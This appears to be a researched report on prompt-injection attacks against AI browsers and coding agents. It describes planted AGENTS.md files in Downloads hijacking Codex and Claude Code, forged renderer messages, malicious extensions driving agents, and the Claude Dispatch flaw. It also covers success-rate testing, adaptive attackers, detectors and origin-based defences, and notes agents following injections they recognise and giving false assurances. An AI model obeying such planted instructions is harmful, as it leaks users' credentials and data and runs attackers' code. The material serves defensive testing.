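To show that a website could deliver the file, Forever Security built a page that saved an AGENTS.md file as the visitor clicked away. The news site BleepingComputer tried the page. David said that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but displayed a notification, while Brave asked for approval first. A person might notice the notification, but nobody would see it if an agent were browsing alone.

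Forever Security then ran the customer's file against Codex on an isolated virtual machine. Codex changed its own settings and ran the attacker's command in more than 90 percent of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the real package ran only once (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*). Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads becomes one once the user has worked there. The changed settings apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in other projects also run the attacker's command.

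Forever Security had no captured file for Claude Code and wrote its own. The file asked Claude to redirect its requests to a server the researchers controlled. Each request carried the user's login token, and the researchers used a stolen token to pose as the user. This worked in about half of the attempts. *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that running code in the same session succeeded only about a fifth of the time. Claude normally asks for approval before making such a change, and it often refuses to make it.

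A Claude Code session started in a subfolder of Downloads can still pick up an AGENTS.md file planted in Downloads. Cornelißen explains that Claude Code now reads AGENTS.md files in the folder where it starts and in every folder above it, unless a CLAUDE.md file takes their place.

Forever Security also says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. Its customers are companies, and a company may be counted even if only one employee does this, so the share of individual users is probably much lower. The company sells monitoring for AI agents, and all these rates are its own figures.

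#### The makers' response

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commented on the research, according to VPNLab.io's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026). Both already advise users to start coding agents in a project's own folder. Forever Security argues there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as intended.

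This seems too generous, because a coding agent could ignore instruction files in Downloads or show them to the user first, much as an operating system asks about a downloaded program. Comet's agent was also meant to be able to open local folders, but Perplexity removed that ability after Zenity Labs showed the danger. Until the makers of coding agents make a similar change, users can avoid the problem by never starting a coding agent in Downloads or their home folder.

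### Forged messages from a hijacked page

Lee and colleagues (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) studied a more demanding attack, in which the attacker has already exploited a bug to take over the renderer of a hostile page. In an ordinary browser, site isolation would still protect other sites. They asked whether an agent would let the attacker reach those sites anyway.

Lee and colleagues examined two open-source AI browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven Chrome extensions, including Sider, which had six million users. They chose open-source browsers because closed ones are much harder to analyse. None of the main products in this reference was among the nine, so the results are a reason to question Comet or Gemini in Chrome but aren't evidence against them.

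In the typical design, the user types a request into a side panel, which sends it as an internal message to a trusted background process. That process communicates with the model and directs the agent. An extension also places a small script in each page, partly to read the page. The script runs in the same renderer as the page and can also send messages to the background process. The background process did not check which part of the browser had sent a message, so an attacker who controlled the renderer could send one that looked like a new request from the user.

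The model then receives the attacker's words as the user's request, as in the CometJacking attack, so training it to distrust page text does not help.

Eight of the nine products accepted forged requests. The exception, WebPilot, only reads and summarises pages, so the attacker had no useful action to trigger. A second attack, which requested the agent's stored data from the browser, worked on all nine. Seven exposed the key to the user's account with a model provider, and the other two exposed the user's name and email address.

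In one demonstration, BrowserOS was logged in to a test copy of a site where researchers submit papers. A forged request made the agent download an unpublished paper, open the saved file through its local address, summarise the abstract and send the summary out in a web address. In another demonstration, an extension called Nanobrowser wrote a phishing email based on the user's earlier chats and sent it from the user's Gmail account.

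Lee and colleagues ran these attacks on an older version of Chromium with known bugs. An attacker would need a new bug to do the same to an up-to-date browser. By their count, researchers disclosed about six memory errors in Chrome each month between 2023 and 2025, and at least one every two months allowed an attacker to run code in a renderer. The attacker would normally then need a second bug to escape the sandbox, but the agent makes it unnecessary.

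#### Four defences

The paper proposes four defences for developers:

1. Check where each request came from, and accept only those from the user's side panel. The main process labels the sender of every message, so a hijacked renderer can't fake the label.
2. Stop renderers from reading the agent's stored data directly.
3. Share as little information as possible with renderers, and keep work that involves secrets in the background process.
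4. Protect the user's request from planted text. The part of the agent that makes the plan should not see page content, and a second model should compare each action with the plan and the request.

The first three are ordinary software fixes that don't depend on a model's judgement. The fourth is meant to stop indirect prompt injection, and Lee and colleagues tested it with 100 attempts on each of two products. Without it, the attacks succeeded in 89 percent of attempts on BrowserOS and 52 percent on Nanobrowser, and with it they all failed.

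The protection reduced the share of ordinary tasks that BrowserOS completed from 20 percent to 14 percent, a drop of nearly a third, which Lee and colleagues call modest. Nanobrowser's results hardly changed. The planted instructions asked for only one action, opening a web address, because longer instructions had consistently failed in earlier trials. Zenity Labs' invitation got Comet through several steps, so those failures may have had more to do with the products or the planted text than with injection in general.

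BrowserOS addressed the reported problems, and the other vendors had not replied when Lee and colleagues wrote the paper. But BrowserOS also changed its design so that requests now go to a small server program on the user's computer. Lee and colleagues found that an attacker's web page could send forged requests to this server. This attack is worse than the earlier one because the attacker no longer has to take over a renderer.

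### Extensions that command the agent

Gal Weizman's BragJack attack starts from a malicious extension instead of a web page. The extension redirected some of the browser's traffic so that the attacker's instructions reached the agent. According to Trent, the five products it worked on also included Gemini in Chrome and Opera Neon. The demonstrations included reading local files, taking screenshots, and using the camera and microphone, though not necessarily on every product.

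Loupia (2026), in *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données*, reports that the extension needed only the permissions that people usually grant to an ad blocker. An ad blocker can't normally read files on the disk or turn on a microphone, but this extension could do both through the agent. Someone who judged the extension by its permission prompt would therefore have underestimated what it could do.

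In November, Weizman used an extension to reach another program through a flaw in Claude Dispatch. This feature lets people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on their computer. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* describes how an extension able to control the claude.ai website could send such work itself and make Claude Desktop run the attacker's code. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), the extension could also approve the prompts meant to protect the user, so approval offers little protection if the attacker controls the page where the user gives it.

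The code could also run on a different computer that used the same Claude account. Weizman gives the example of an employee who signs in to a personal account on a work laptop. A malicious extension in the employee's home browser could then run code on the laptop. The employer may control every extension on its own machines and still have no protection against the one at home.

Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that this removes only one instance of the problem. Other Claude features, including Remote Control in Claude Code, also let a website direct an agent on the computer. OpenAI's extension connects Chrome to Codex, which can switch between the signed-in browser and other tools during a task. A page that Codex reads in Chrome may therefore enter the context of an agent that can also run commands, without first being saved to a file.

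### What the attacker needs first

These attacks differ greatly in how much the attacker must have before starting:

| Attack | What the attacker needs first | What the user does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local files, Comet | An address for the invitation, and a web page | Asks Comet to accept the meeting | Perplexity blocked it in February 2026 |
| Instruction file in Downloads | A way to get the file into the folder, such as a web page | Starts a coding agent there | Open |
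| Forged messages | Control of a page's renderer, through a browser bug | Visits the page with the agent on | BrowserOS addressed the original flaws; the others had not replied |
| BragJack | A malicious extension in the user's browser | Has already installed it | Google and Microsoft issued patches |
| Claude Dispatch | An extension that can control claude.ai | Has installed it and uses Claude Desktop | Anthropic is retiring the feature |

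The calendar attack required the least effort from the attacker, because almost anyone can send an invitation and people use such agents to accept meetings. Perplexity has blocked this attack in Comet, but a reviewer should check early whether any other product's agent can open local files.

The Downloads attack needs two events that may be days apart, and the second depends on a habit that many users don't have. For users who have the habit, it may be the most urgent of the five attacks, because someone outside a laboratory has already written a file for it and the makers have announced no fix.

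Once the user installs a malicious extension, it can wait until the agent has something worth stealing. A new renderer bug is the hardest of these starting points to obtain, and an attacker who has one would probably save it for valuable targets. A published bug may be enough against a browser that hasn't been updated for months, as it was in Lee and colleagues' tests.

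## Measuring how often attacks succeed, and what training and detectors change

A demonstration shows that an attack can work, but someone choosing an AI browser also needs to know how often it works. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that reach the attacker's goal. Published rates vary widely. Anthropic's July 2026 tests of Claude Opus 5 recorded no successful browser attacks, according to The Decoder. In October, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported rates above 90 percent for four other models. Some of the gap comes from the models, but much of it depends on what the testers count as a success and how many times the attacker may try.

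### Setting up a test

A company can test its own browser with a few spare accounts. The tester fills a mailbox and a storage folder with invented documents, so the company loses nothing if the agent deletes them. Each document contains a different marker, such as a customer number that appears nowhere else. If that number later appears in the log of the tester's web server, the tester knows which document leaked.

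The tasks should be ones staff actually ask for, such as summarising a supplier's page or sorting the morning's mail. The tester runs each task on two versions of the same page, one with planted text and one without. If the agent opens the storage folder both times, the planted text probably wasn't the reason. The clean runs also show whether the agent can do the task at all, since an agent that can't find the mailbox will look safe.

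Chen and colleagues used matched pages like these, and some of their other methods are worth copying. They put the agent in a sandbox with made-up private data and reset it to the same state before every attempt. They defined the attacker's goal in advance and checked for it in the agent's answer, the state of the sandbox, or both. The agent's own account isn't enough, as the false assurances in the *AgentTell* study showed.

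Each task needs several runs, because a model can respond differently to the same page. If an attack fails in all 20 independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a success.

For every run, the tester should keep a separate record of each stage:

| Stage | What counts as reaching it | Where to look |
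|---|---|---|
| Instruction followed | The agent takes a step that only the planted text asked for | The agent's actions, compared with the clean run |
| Data read | The agent opens a marked document | The pages and files it opened |
| Account changed | A file, message, setting or permission differs from the starting state | The test account and its activity log |
| Data sent | A marker reaches a server or person outside the task | The test server's log, sent mail, posts and sharing settings |

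An attack need not pass through all four, since a deletion ends at the third.

### Why one refusal is not a pass

Suppose planted text steers the agent in 90 percent of runs. In 80 percent of those runs, the agent reads the marked data, and in 70 percent of the runs that get that far, it sends the data out. The whole chain then succeeds in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4 percent of all runs. The rates can be multiplied because each one after the first counts only the runs that passed the previous stage.

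If a new safeguard cuts the last rate from 70 percent to 7, complete leaks fall to about 5 percent of runs, but the agent still reads the private data in 72 percent of them. That data is then in the context, and perhaps in the agent's memory, where the agent could find it when following a later instruction.

A refusal at an early stage also leaves the later stages untested. If the agent declines to open the mailbox, the run doesn't show whether anything would have stopped it from sending the mail. The tester can test the later action by requesting it directly, as the user, in the test account. Without this test, a reworded injection that gets past the refusal may turn out to face no other barrier.

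*WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured both how often the agent completed the attacker's goal and how often it took at least one step towards it, and a defence looked much more effective on the first measure. The attack spread its instructions over several points on the agent's route through a simulated website, whereas most earlier attacks had relied on one. On the longest tasks on a simulated GitLab site, the agent completed the attacker's goal in 67 percent of runs and took at least one step towards it in 96 percent. Adding a fixed warning to the agent's standing instructions reduced complete attacks to 29 percent of runs, but the agent still took at least one step towards the attacker's goal in 92 percent.

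They also counted the runs in which the agent achieved the attacker's goal and then finished the user's task. Across all the long tasks, this happened 48 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for the best of six earlier attacks. If they checked only whether the task was finished, a user would have noticed nothing wrong in those runs and a tester would have scored them as safe.

Some caution is warranted about the exact percentages, because the GitLab figures appear to rest on 24 runs each and the main target was DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, an open model from 2025. Liu and colleagues also simplified the websites, so that an agent wouldn't seem safe merely because it couldn't use the buttons. With seven other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, the agent took at least one step towards the attacker's goal in 29 percent of runs or more.

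### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

An attacker can retry, so even a 1 percent success rate per attempt can make a successful attack likely. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, which leaves about a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

Real attempts are not independent. If one email fails because the model recognises the trick, ninety-nine similar emails will probably fail too. But an attacker who learns from each failure can make the next attempt more likely to succeed. The vendor may also notice the attempts and block them.

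VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface without safeguards. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, eight attempts would have a 79 percent chance of at least one success. The testers needed 200 attempts to reach 78.6 percent, and with safeguards on, 200 attempts reached 57.1 percent. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to break than others, so repeating the attack helped less than the calculation predicts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts on the same model failed, so a rate measured for one kind of work can't be assumed to hold for another.

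The formula also doesn't distinguish between an attacker who sends a hundred versions of an email to one finance director and an attacker who sends one email to a hundred employees. The second attacker needs only one of the employees' agents to obey, doesn't have to learn anything between attempts, and has many chances at a company with many users.

### Training the model against attacks

Vendors lower the attack success rate mainly by training the model to ignore planted instructions and by running a detector that screens pages. The training needs a steady supply of attacks that still work. For Atlas's agent, OpenAI generates them with a language model it trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts so that the model gradually succeeds more often.

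The cycle runs as follows:

1. The attacker model drafts a piece of planted text.
2. A simulator works out how the browser agent would respond and returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the text and runs the simulation again, several times over, before it settles on a final attack.
4. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacks, giving priority to those that currently succeed.
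5. Engineers use the traces to improve the monitoring, the standing instructions and other safeguards around the model.

OpenAI gives several reasons for training its automated attacker with reinforcement learning. A serious attack may succeed or fail only after many steps, and this method can use such a delayed result. It also resembles how human attackers try things and keep what succeeds. Finally, the attacker improves whenever OpenAI's underlying models do.

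The last of these has a drawback, because outsiders can use better models too. OpenAI says its own attacker has two advantages: it sees the agent's private reasoning, which the company hides from users, and it can use far more computing power for the search. The search found attack strategies that had not come up in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports, including one that produced the resignation letter.

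It is hard to judge how much safer the retraining made Atlas, because OpenAI gave no attack success rate from before or after it. The model learns to resist only the attacks in its training and those that closely resemble them, a weakness that Ye and colleagues pointed out. OpenAI also concedes that the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees difficult.

### Detectors that screen pages

A detector is a separate program, often a small language model, that checks each page for planted instructions. If it flags a page, the browser can withhold the page from the agent, remove the suspicious part or warn the user. A detector can fail by missing an attack or by flagging an innocent page. False alarms are easy to underestimate as a problem, because web pages are full of legitimate instructions, from "click here to continue" to whole help articles.

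*BrowseSafe++*, by researchers at Perplexity and two American universities, has the most realistic test of detectors so far. Their earlier collection, BrowseSafe, used invented attacks. The new one has 38,675 pairs of pages, and 32,187 of these contain injections that a working browser agent came across on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Chen and colleagues kept each injection word for word and rewrote the private details around it. They also made a clean copy of every page so that a detector couldn't score well just by learning which topics or layouts attackers favour.

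The table shows how some of the detectors did on pages supplied as HTML, the code of a web page. The figures for missed attacks are calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates, on the basis that half the pages contained an attack.

| Detector | Clean pages flagged | Attacked pages missed |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.4% | About 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.0% | About 20% |
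| GPT-6 Astra | 14.3% | About 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.3% | About 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | About 89% |

For most of the general-purpose models, missing fewer attacks meant flagging more harmless pages. Sonnet 5 missed almost no attacks but flagged a quarter of the harmless pages. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model that Chen and colleagues trained specifically for detection, largely avoided this trade-off. It also costs about 18 cents per thousand pages, compared with 19 dollars or more for the leading general models. The difference matters because a browser has to check every page the agent reads.

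BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage, though, because it learned from other pages in the same collection. It also did worse on other formats, flagging 7.4 percent of clean pages when it read them as simplified text. The format matters even more for some general models. GPT-5.4 nano was right only 59 percent of the time on screenshots, where guessing would be right about half the time. A buyer should therefore ask whether the vendor tested its detector on the same kind of input the agent receives.

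#### How many alarms are real

Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 pages and one of them contains an injection. At the rates in the table, BrowseSafe-Guard would flag about 13 clean pages along with the dangerous one, and GPT-6 Astra about 143. Typical pages may cause fewer false alarms, because Chen and colleagues deliberately kept confusing but harmless instructions in their clean copies, but most alarms would still be false.

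The same problem appeared when Chen and colleagues collected their pages. The working agent's classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages, and the researchers added others that matched certain patterns. Three models then each checked every page twice for an attack, and only 58,036 pages were classified as containing one in at least four of the six checks. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, only about one in ten of its flags would have been right. The classifier may have been designed to be cautious, but a product that stopped work at every such flag would soon annoy its users.

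This collection method also favours the detectors. The benchmark included a page only if the classifier or the patterns flagged it and several models recognised the attack. It excluded any injection that none of them noticed, so detectors probably miss a larger share of attacks in practice than in the test.

#### Recognising an attack and obeying it anyway

Being able to recognise an injection often doesn't stop a model from following it. Chen and colleagues gave fifteen models the same pages twice, once to classify and once as part of an ordinary task. In 74 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, it had flagged the same page as an attack in the classification test. Sonnet 5 both flagged the page and followed the injection on about 20 percent of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on about 2 percent.

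The model presumably checks for attacks when asked to, and otherwise focuses on the user's task. A vendor therefore can't cite a model's skill at detecting attacks as evidence that its agent is safe. The check has to run separately, and the browser's software has to act on the result before the page reaches the agent.

Removing suspicious text can also keep the agent from finishing the user's task. Liu and colleagues tried filters that cut out any segment a detector flagged. On the simulated GitLab site, complete attacks fell from 67 to 4 percent, but the share of user tasks that the agent finished also fell, from 75 percent to between 50 and 58. In a test with folders of files, the filters stopped every attack, which would have looked like complete protection in a test without user tasks. But the agent finished none of the user's tasks, because the filters had removed the file and folder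 information it needed to navigate.

### The published rates

Anthropic has published browser figures for longer than most. In its 2025 pilot of Claude in Chrome, 23.6 percent of attacks succeeded across 123 test cases when the safeguards were off. That figure is now history. The table sets it beside more recent ones:

| Model | Kind of test | Conditions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
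| Claude in the 2025 pilot | Browser | 123 cases, no safeguards | 23.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Browser | 148 environments, no safeguards | 0.68%, or 1 of 148 |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | General test by Gray Swan, a security firm | 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The Mythos Preview figure comes from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, which summarizes that model's system card. A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. The Opus 5 figures come from The Decoder. Anthropic lists browser use among the areas where Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8. On the Gray Swan test, Opus 4.8 failed 5.5 percent of the time after 15 attempts.

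The scenarios changed between these tests, so the rows aren't directly comparable, but the fall from nearly a quarter to zero is too large to be an accident of the test set. Zero successes in 129 scenarios don't prove that the true rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, a true rate of up to about 2.3 percent could have produced the same result.

In early September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 called Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it included, which suggests an attack success rate at or near zero in the browser.

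Both documents also contain warnings. Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Anthropic found this in a general audit of the model's behaviour, not in a browser test, but the fake security notice and several of the attacks on Comet relied on false authorisation. Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances. Anyone deploying a newer Claude model should check the matching part of its card. The card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also covers prompt injection.

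A success rate also depends on how successes are counted. In a post about its browser extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment and reported the share of all attacks that succeeded. If exactly one of the 100 attempts had worked in each environment, the rate would be 1 percent, even though the attacker would have succeeded in every environment. A buyer who wants to know the risk from a persistent attacker needs the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded.

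#### OpenAI's and Google's models

Outside tests allow some comparison with other developers. *Prompt Injection Robustness* gives results for 14 models on a benchmark that allowed up to 100 attempts. Attackers succeeded against Mythos Preview in 4.8 percent of cases and against the weakest Gemini model in 75.6 percent. Google has released stronger models since. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, which tests attacks on office work such as analysing a bond portfolio, is the only one known to have recorded successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has a reason to advertise difficult attacks. If its claim is accurate, Gemini 4 Carbon resisted the other benchmarks, which is good news for Google, but the result also shows that a harder test can find successful attacks where easier ones found none.

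These tests mostly measure models, whereas a buyer chooses a product. The extension flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude in Chrome would not have affected any figure in the table, because it involved no planted text for the model to resist. Constantin reported that the flaw was one of four attacks on AI agents that separate research teams published within ten days in July 2026. The zero for Opus 5 is from the same month.

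### Attacks that adapt

Most real injections are ineffective. When Chen and colleagues tested the injections from *BrowseSafe++* unchanged on seven models acting as agents, between 0.49 and 4 percent reached their goal. A company that tested its browser by replaying known attacks would get similar figures and might be satisfied with them.

Chen and colleagues then let the attacker learn. If an injection failed, one model studied what the agent had done and another rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks. The rewriting could change the planted text but not the user's task or the rest of the page. These are the results:

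| Model | Success as found | Success after adapting | After adapting, when the goal was to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

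The first column predicts the second poorly. GPT-5.5 resisted the unchanged attacks best, but after adaptation the attacker succeeded more than twice as often against it as against Sonnet 5. The formula for independent attempts also fails here. Over 64 attempts, it would predict a 27 percent chance of success against GPT-5.5 and 73 percent against Sonnet 5, which reverses the actual order.

The last column matters most for action chains. An attacker can often make an agent give a false answer, but making it change something was harder against every model, and much harder against Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. A single overall rate would hide this difference. It would overstate Sonnet 5's risk for someone worried mainly about deleted files and understate it for someone who relies on the agent's summaries.

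The attacker in this test had advantages that a real attacker would lack, including a detailed view of the agent's actions and a sandbox that reset after every failure. But a real attacker can partly make up for this by rehearsing on a test account, as Zenity Labs pointed out about Comet. The seven models also don't include GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5, and a finished product may add safeguards that a bare model lacks. The results are therefore more useful as evidence that fixed tests understate the danger than as an estimate of how often a current browser would fail.

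### Two readings of a low rate

OpenAI is optimistic about falling attack success rates. It compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate but which banks and email providers can make harder and less profitable. If the company finds new attacks before criminals do and quickly fixes the weaknesses they exploit, each attack becomes harder to develop and works for less time. The drop in Anthropic's figures since 2025 and the gap between Sonnet 5 and the weaker models in the adaptive test both support the general idea that sustained work helps.

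The objection is that the vendor has to stop every attempt, because a persistent attacker needs only one success. Repairs also have to be made quickly. OpenAI could retrain Atlas against an attack from its own laboratory, but two attacks that Zenity reported in January 2026 still worked in August. Changing vendors may not help as much as a buyer hopes, since the attacker eventually succeeded against all seven models in 284 of Chen and colleagues' 1,024 tasks.

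The optimistic view fits a criminal who sends the same trick to millions of people and gives up when it stops making money. A low success rate mainly delays an attacker who wants one particular company's files and can spend weeks on a single mailbox, so the view fits that case much less well.

In the post that describes its automated attacker, OpenAI calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has likewise warned that the problem may never go away. A company that gives an agent access to critical accounts therefore has to decide what the agent could still do after an attack gets past both the model and the detector.

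## Limiting where data and actions can go

A limit in the browser's software, such as Perplexity's block on local files in Comet, can still hold after an attack has got past the model. The simplest limits switch off an ability, while the most detailed ones track where each piece of text came from and who may read it. More detailed limits let the agent do more, but they need more work from browser makers and often from websites.

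### Removing an ability

A user can give the agent its own browser profile, with separate cookies, history and saved passwords, and leave that profile logged out of everything. This stops both the leaking and the deleting branches of the supplier example. If a task needs one account, the user can sign in to that account alone.

A new browser profile doesn't restrict local files or downloads, and it helps less as users sign in to more accounts. A service connected to the user's account with the AI company may also remain available in the new profile, so the user should disconnect it separately.

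Trail of Bits recommends that browser makers use a stricter version of the same idea, an isolated browser. Users could log in again inside it when a task requires an account, though this would be somewhat less convenient. Trail of Bits also suggests replacing broad tools with narrow ones, such as a tool that works only with Gmail, but a browser might need dozens of these and would still handle unfamiliar sites poorly.

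Blocking downloads stops a hostile page from leaving an instruction file for a coding agent, but it also rules out some of the work companies most want to hand over. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), Google's account of agent security for businesses, gives the example of an agent that logs in to several billing sites and downloads the month's invoices as PDFs.

#### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers a package of such restrictions as a single setting called Lockdown Mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for business, education and healthcare plans. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and business accounts that customers set up themselves.

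Lockdown Mode is meant to stop data from leaving ChatGPT. When it is on, ChatGPT can read only copies of web pages that OpenAI has already cached, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network and an attacker's server never receives a web address with data in it. OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists further restrictions: the setting turns off agent mode and deep research, prevents ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis, and limits images from the web.

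Turning off agent mode is a drastic way to secure an AI browser, because it leaves the user with a chat assistant that can't act on websites. Neither branch of the attack could run. ChatGPT could still summarise the supplier's page if OpenAI had a recent copy, but it couldn't fill in an order form on the same site.

The setting also has gaps that a company should check:

- It doesn't affect network access in Codex. OpenAI first released its Chrome extension for Codex, and the help page doesn't mention the extension, so a reviewer should test whether it still works with Lockdown Mode on.
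- Personal users can turn the setting off for a single chat.
- In workspaces that a company manages, connected apps keep working unless an administrator removes them.

For those apps, OpenAI advises administrators to consider who could see the result of each action. It discourages actions that write data, even in trusted apps, unless their company can be sure an attacker won't see the result. This is sound advice, because the attacker in the Reddit case collected a login code from a public comment. OpenAI also warns that planted text can still reach the model and cause a wrong answer.

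### Limits by origin

#### The rule of one origin

Removing the agent's sessions is excessive if the user only wants help with one logged-in site. Trail of Bits therefore proposes a version of the same-origin policy for agents. The browser keeps a list of the origins whose content has entered the chat, and the list determines where the agent may send requests:

- If the list is empty, the agent may contact any site.
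- If it contains one origin, the agent may contact only that origin.
- If it contains several, the agent may not send any requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

Each attached file counts as a separate origin. Web search needs special treatment because its results come from many sites and the query can carry data out. Trail of Bits would allow a search only while the list is empty.

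Under this rule, once the agent has read the supplier's page, it can contact only the supplier's site, so both branches of the attack stop before it opens the mail or storage tab. The rule doesn't require anyone to recognise the planted review or log out of anything. But it would also stop an agent from comparing hotel prices, since it couldn't open a second hotel's site after reading the first.

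The rule does not stop an attack that stays within one origin. The fake security notice that led Claude to delete emails was in the same webmail account as the emails. A planted message on Instagram could make an agent send private details through Instagram's chat.

#### SOPGuard

The browser could instead let the agent move between sites and interrupt it only when it is about to copy data from one to another. Wang and colleagues built this into BrowserOS in June 2026 and named it SOPGuard. It works in four steps:

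1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the text with the page's origin.
2. When the model writes something new, such as a summary, SOPGuard asks the model which earlier texts it used. The new text inherits their labels.
3. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin.
4. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses the action and asks the user to approve or deny it.

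The second step is the difficult one, because SOPGuard would raise many false alarms if it attached every origin in the agent's history to every new text. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3, the inferred origins matched the correct ones with a score of at least 0.955 out of 1, even when the agent had read from ten origins.

SOPGuard stopped all unauthorised transfers in Wang and colleagues' tests. Without it, BrowserOS leaked data in every test where it had to summarise a page containing a frame from another site. Tasks took 2 to 6 percent longer with SOPGuard, and the agent completed about as many of them.

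The zero result could have missed partial or reworded leaks, because Wang and colleagues counted a transfer only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted. SOPGuard is also only partly a limit outside the model, because it relies on a model to trace the data, and that model may read text from an attacker.

In the supplier example, SOPGuard would require confirmation before the agent typed the stolen prices into a form on another site. Wang and colleagues list tools that fill in fields and type text as subject to this check, but not tools that load a web address, so the leak at L4 might get past it. The deleting branch would continue, because clicking "Delete" doesn't write data from one site into another.

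#### Chrome's permitted origins and action checker

Google combines origin limits with a second model. Parker (2025) described the design in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* on 8 December 2025, seven weeks before auto browse launched. For each task, a gating function selects the relevant origins and sorts them into two sets. The agent can read content from "read-only" origins, and can read, click and type on "read-writable" ones.

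The gating function doesn't see web content, so planted text can't directly influence its decision to add a site. Chrome withholds frames from unrelated origins, such as advertisements, before the page reaches the model. It also restricts model-written addresses to known, public ones, because a new address could contain private data. This check should stop L4. Search queries are harder to restrict, since each new query normally produces a new address, and Parker doesn't explain how Chrome treats them.

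The second model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, checks every action the agent proposes. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page content, and decides only whether the action serves the user's goal. If it rejects the action, the agent has to plan again and, after repeated failures, can hand control back to the user.

This arrangement makes the Critic hard to manipulate but also gives it less information. Opening cloud storage has nothing to do with summarising a supplier's page, so the Critic should reject it. The Google Drive deletion would be harder for it to catch because the deletion fitted the user's request. The Critic also relies on a model's judgement rather than a fixed rule about addresses, and an attacker who controls the agent may influence the proposed action the Critic receives.

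It is unclear how much of the design Chrome uses today. Parker said the first version tracked only the read-writable set. An agent that needed to read the user's mail could therefore also have sent or deleted mail, unless another check stopped it. In August 2026, Berschadski wrote that Chrome limits the agent to sites relevant to the task, but didn't mention a read-only set.

Gemini in Chrome read a frame from another origin in the University of Washington study in early 2026, and Zenity's attack made it delete live AWS servers. These results don't prove that the full design fails, because the testers may have used a version or mode without it. A buyer should ask Google which parts of the design are active and repeat the frame test.

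Companies that pay for Chrome Enterprise Premium can also apply their data-loss rules to the agent. According to Berschadski, an agent can't access or export data unless the employee is authorised to do so. This limit won't stop most of the attacks in earlier sections, because the victims were allowed to read, share and delete the data themselves.

### Limits by what an action does

If an agent is allowed to click in webmail, neither an origin limit nor a rule about clicks can distinguish archiving a message from deleting it. Even a rule against opening a particular site can fail. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked an agent from going directly to Hacker News, but it got there by searching on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result.

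A system called ceLLMate checks the requests that the browser sends to a website's server. Requests have a more stable meaning than clicks. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, one type of request always adds a login key to the user's account, whichever button triggered it.

In ceLLMate, the website's operator publishes a list that matches requests to named actions, such as "view cart" or "place order". The operator or another trusted party also writes policies that allow an action, deny it, or allow it under a condition. For example, a shopping site could let an agent place orders of up to 50 dollars. ceLLMate can also count how often the agent has used a permission, so that a policy can stop it from placing two orders of 49 dollars.

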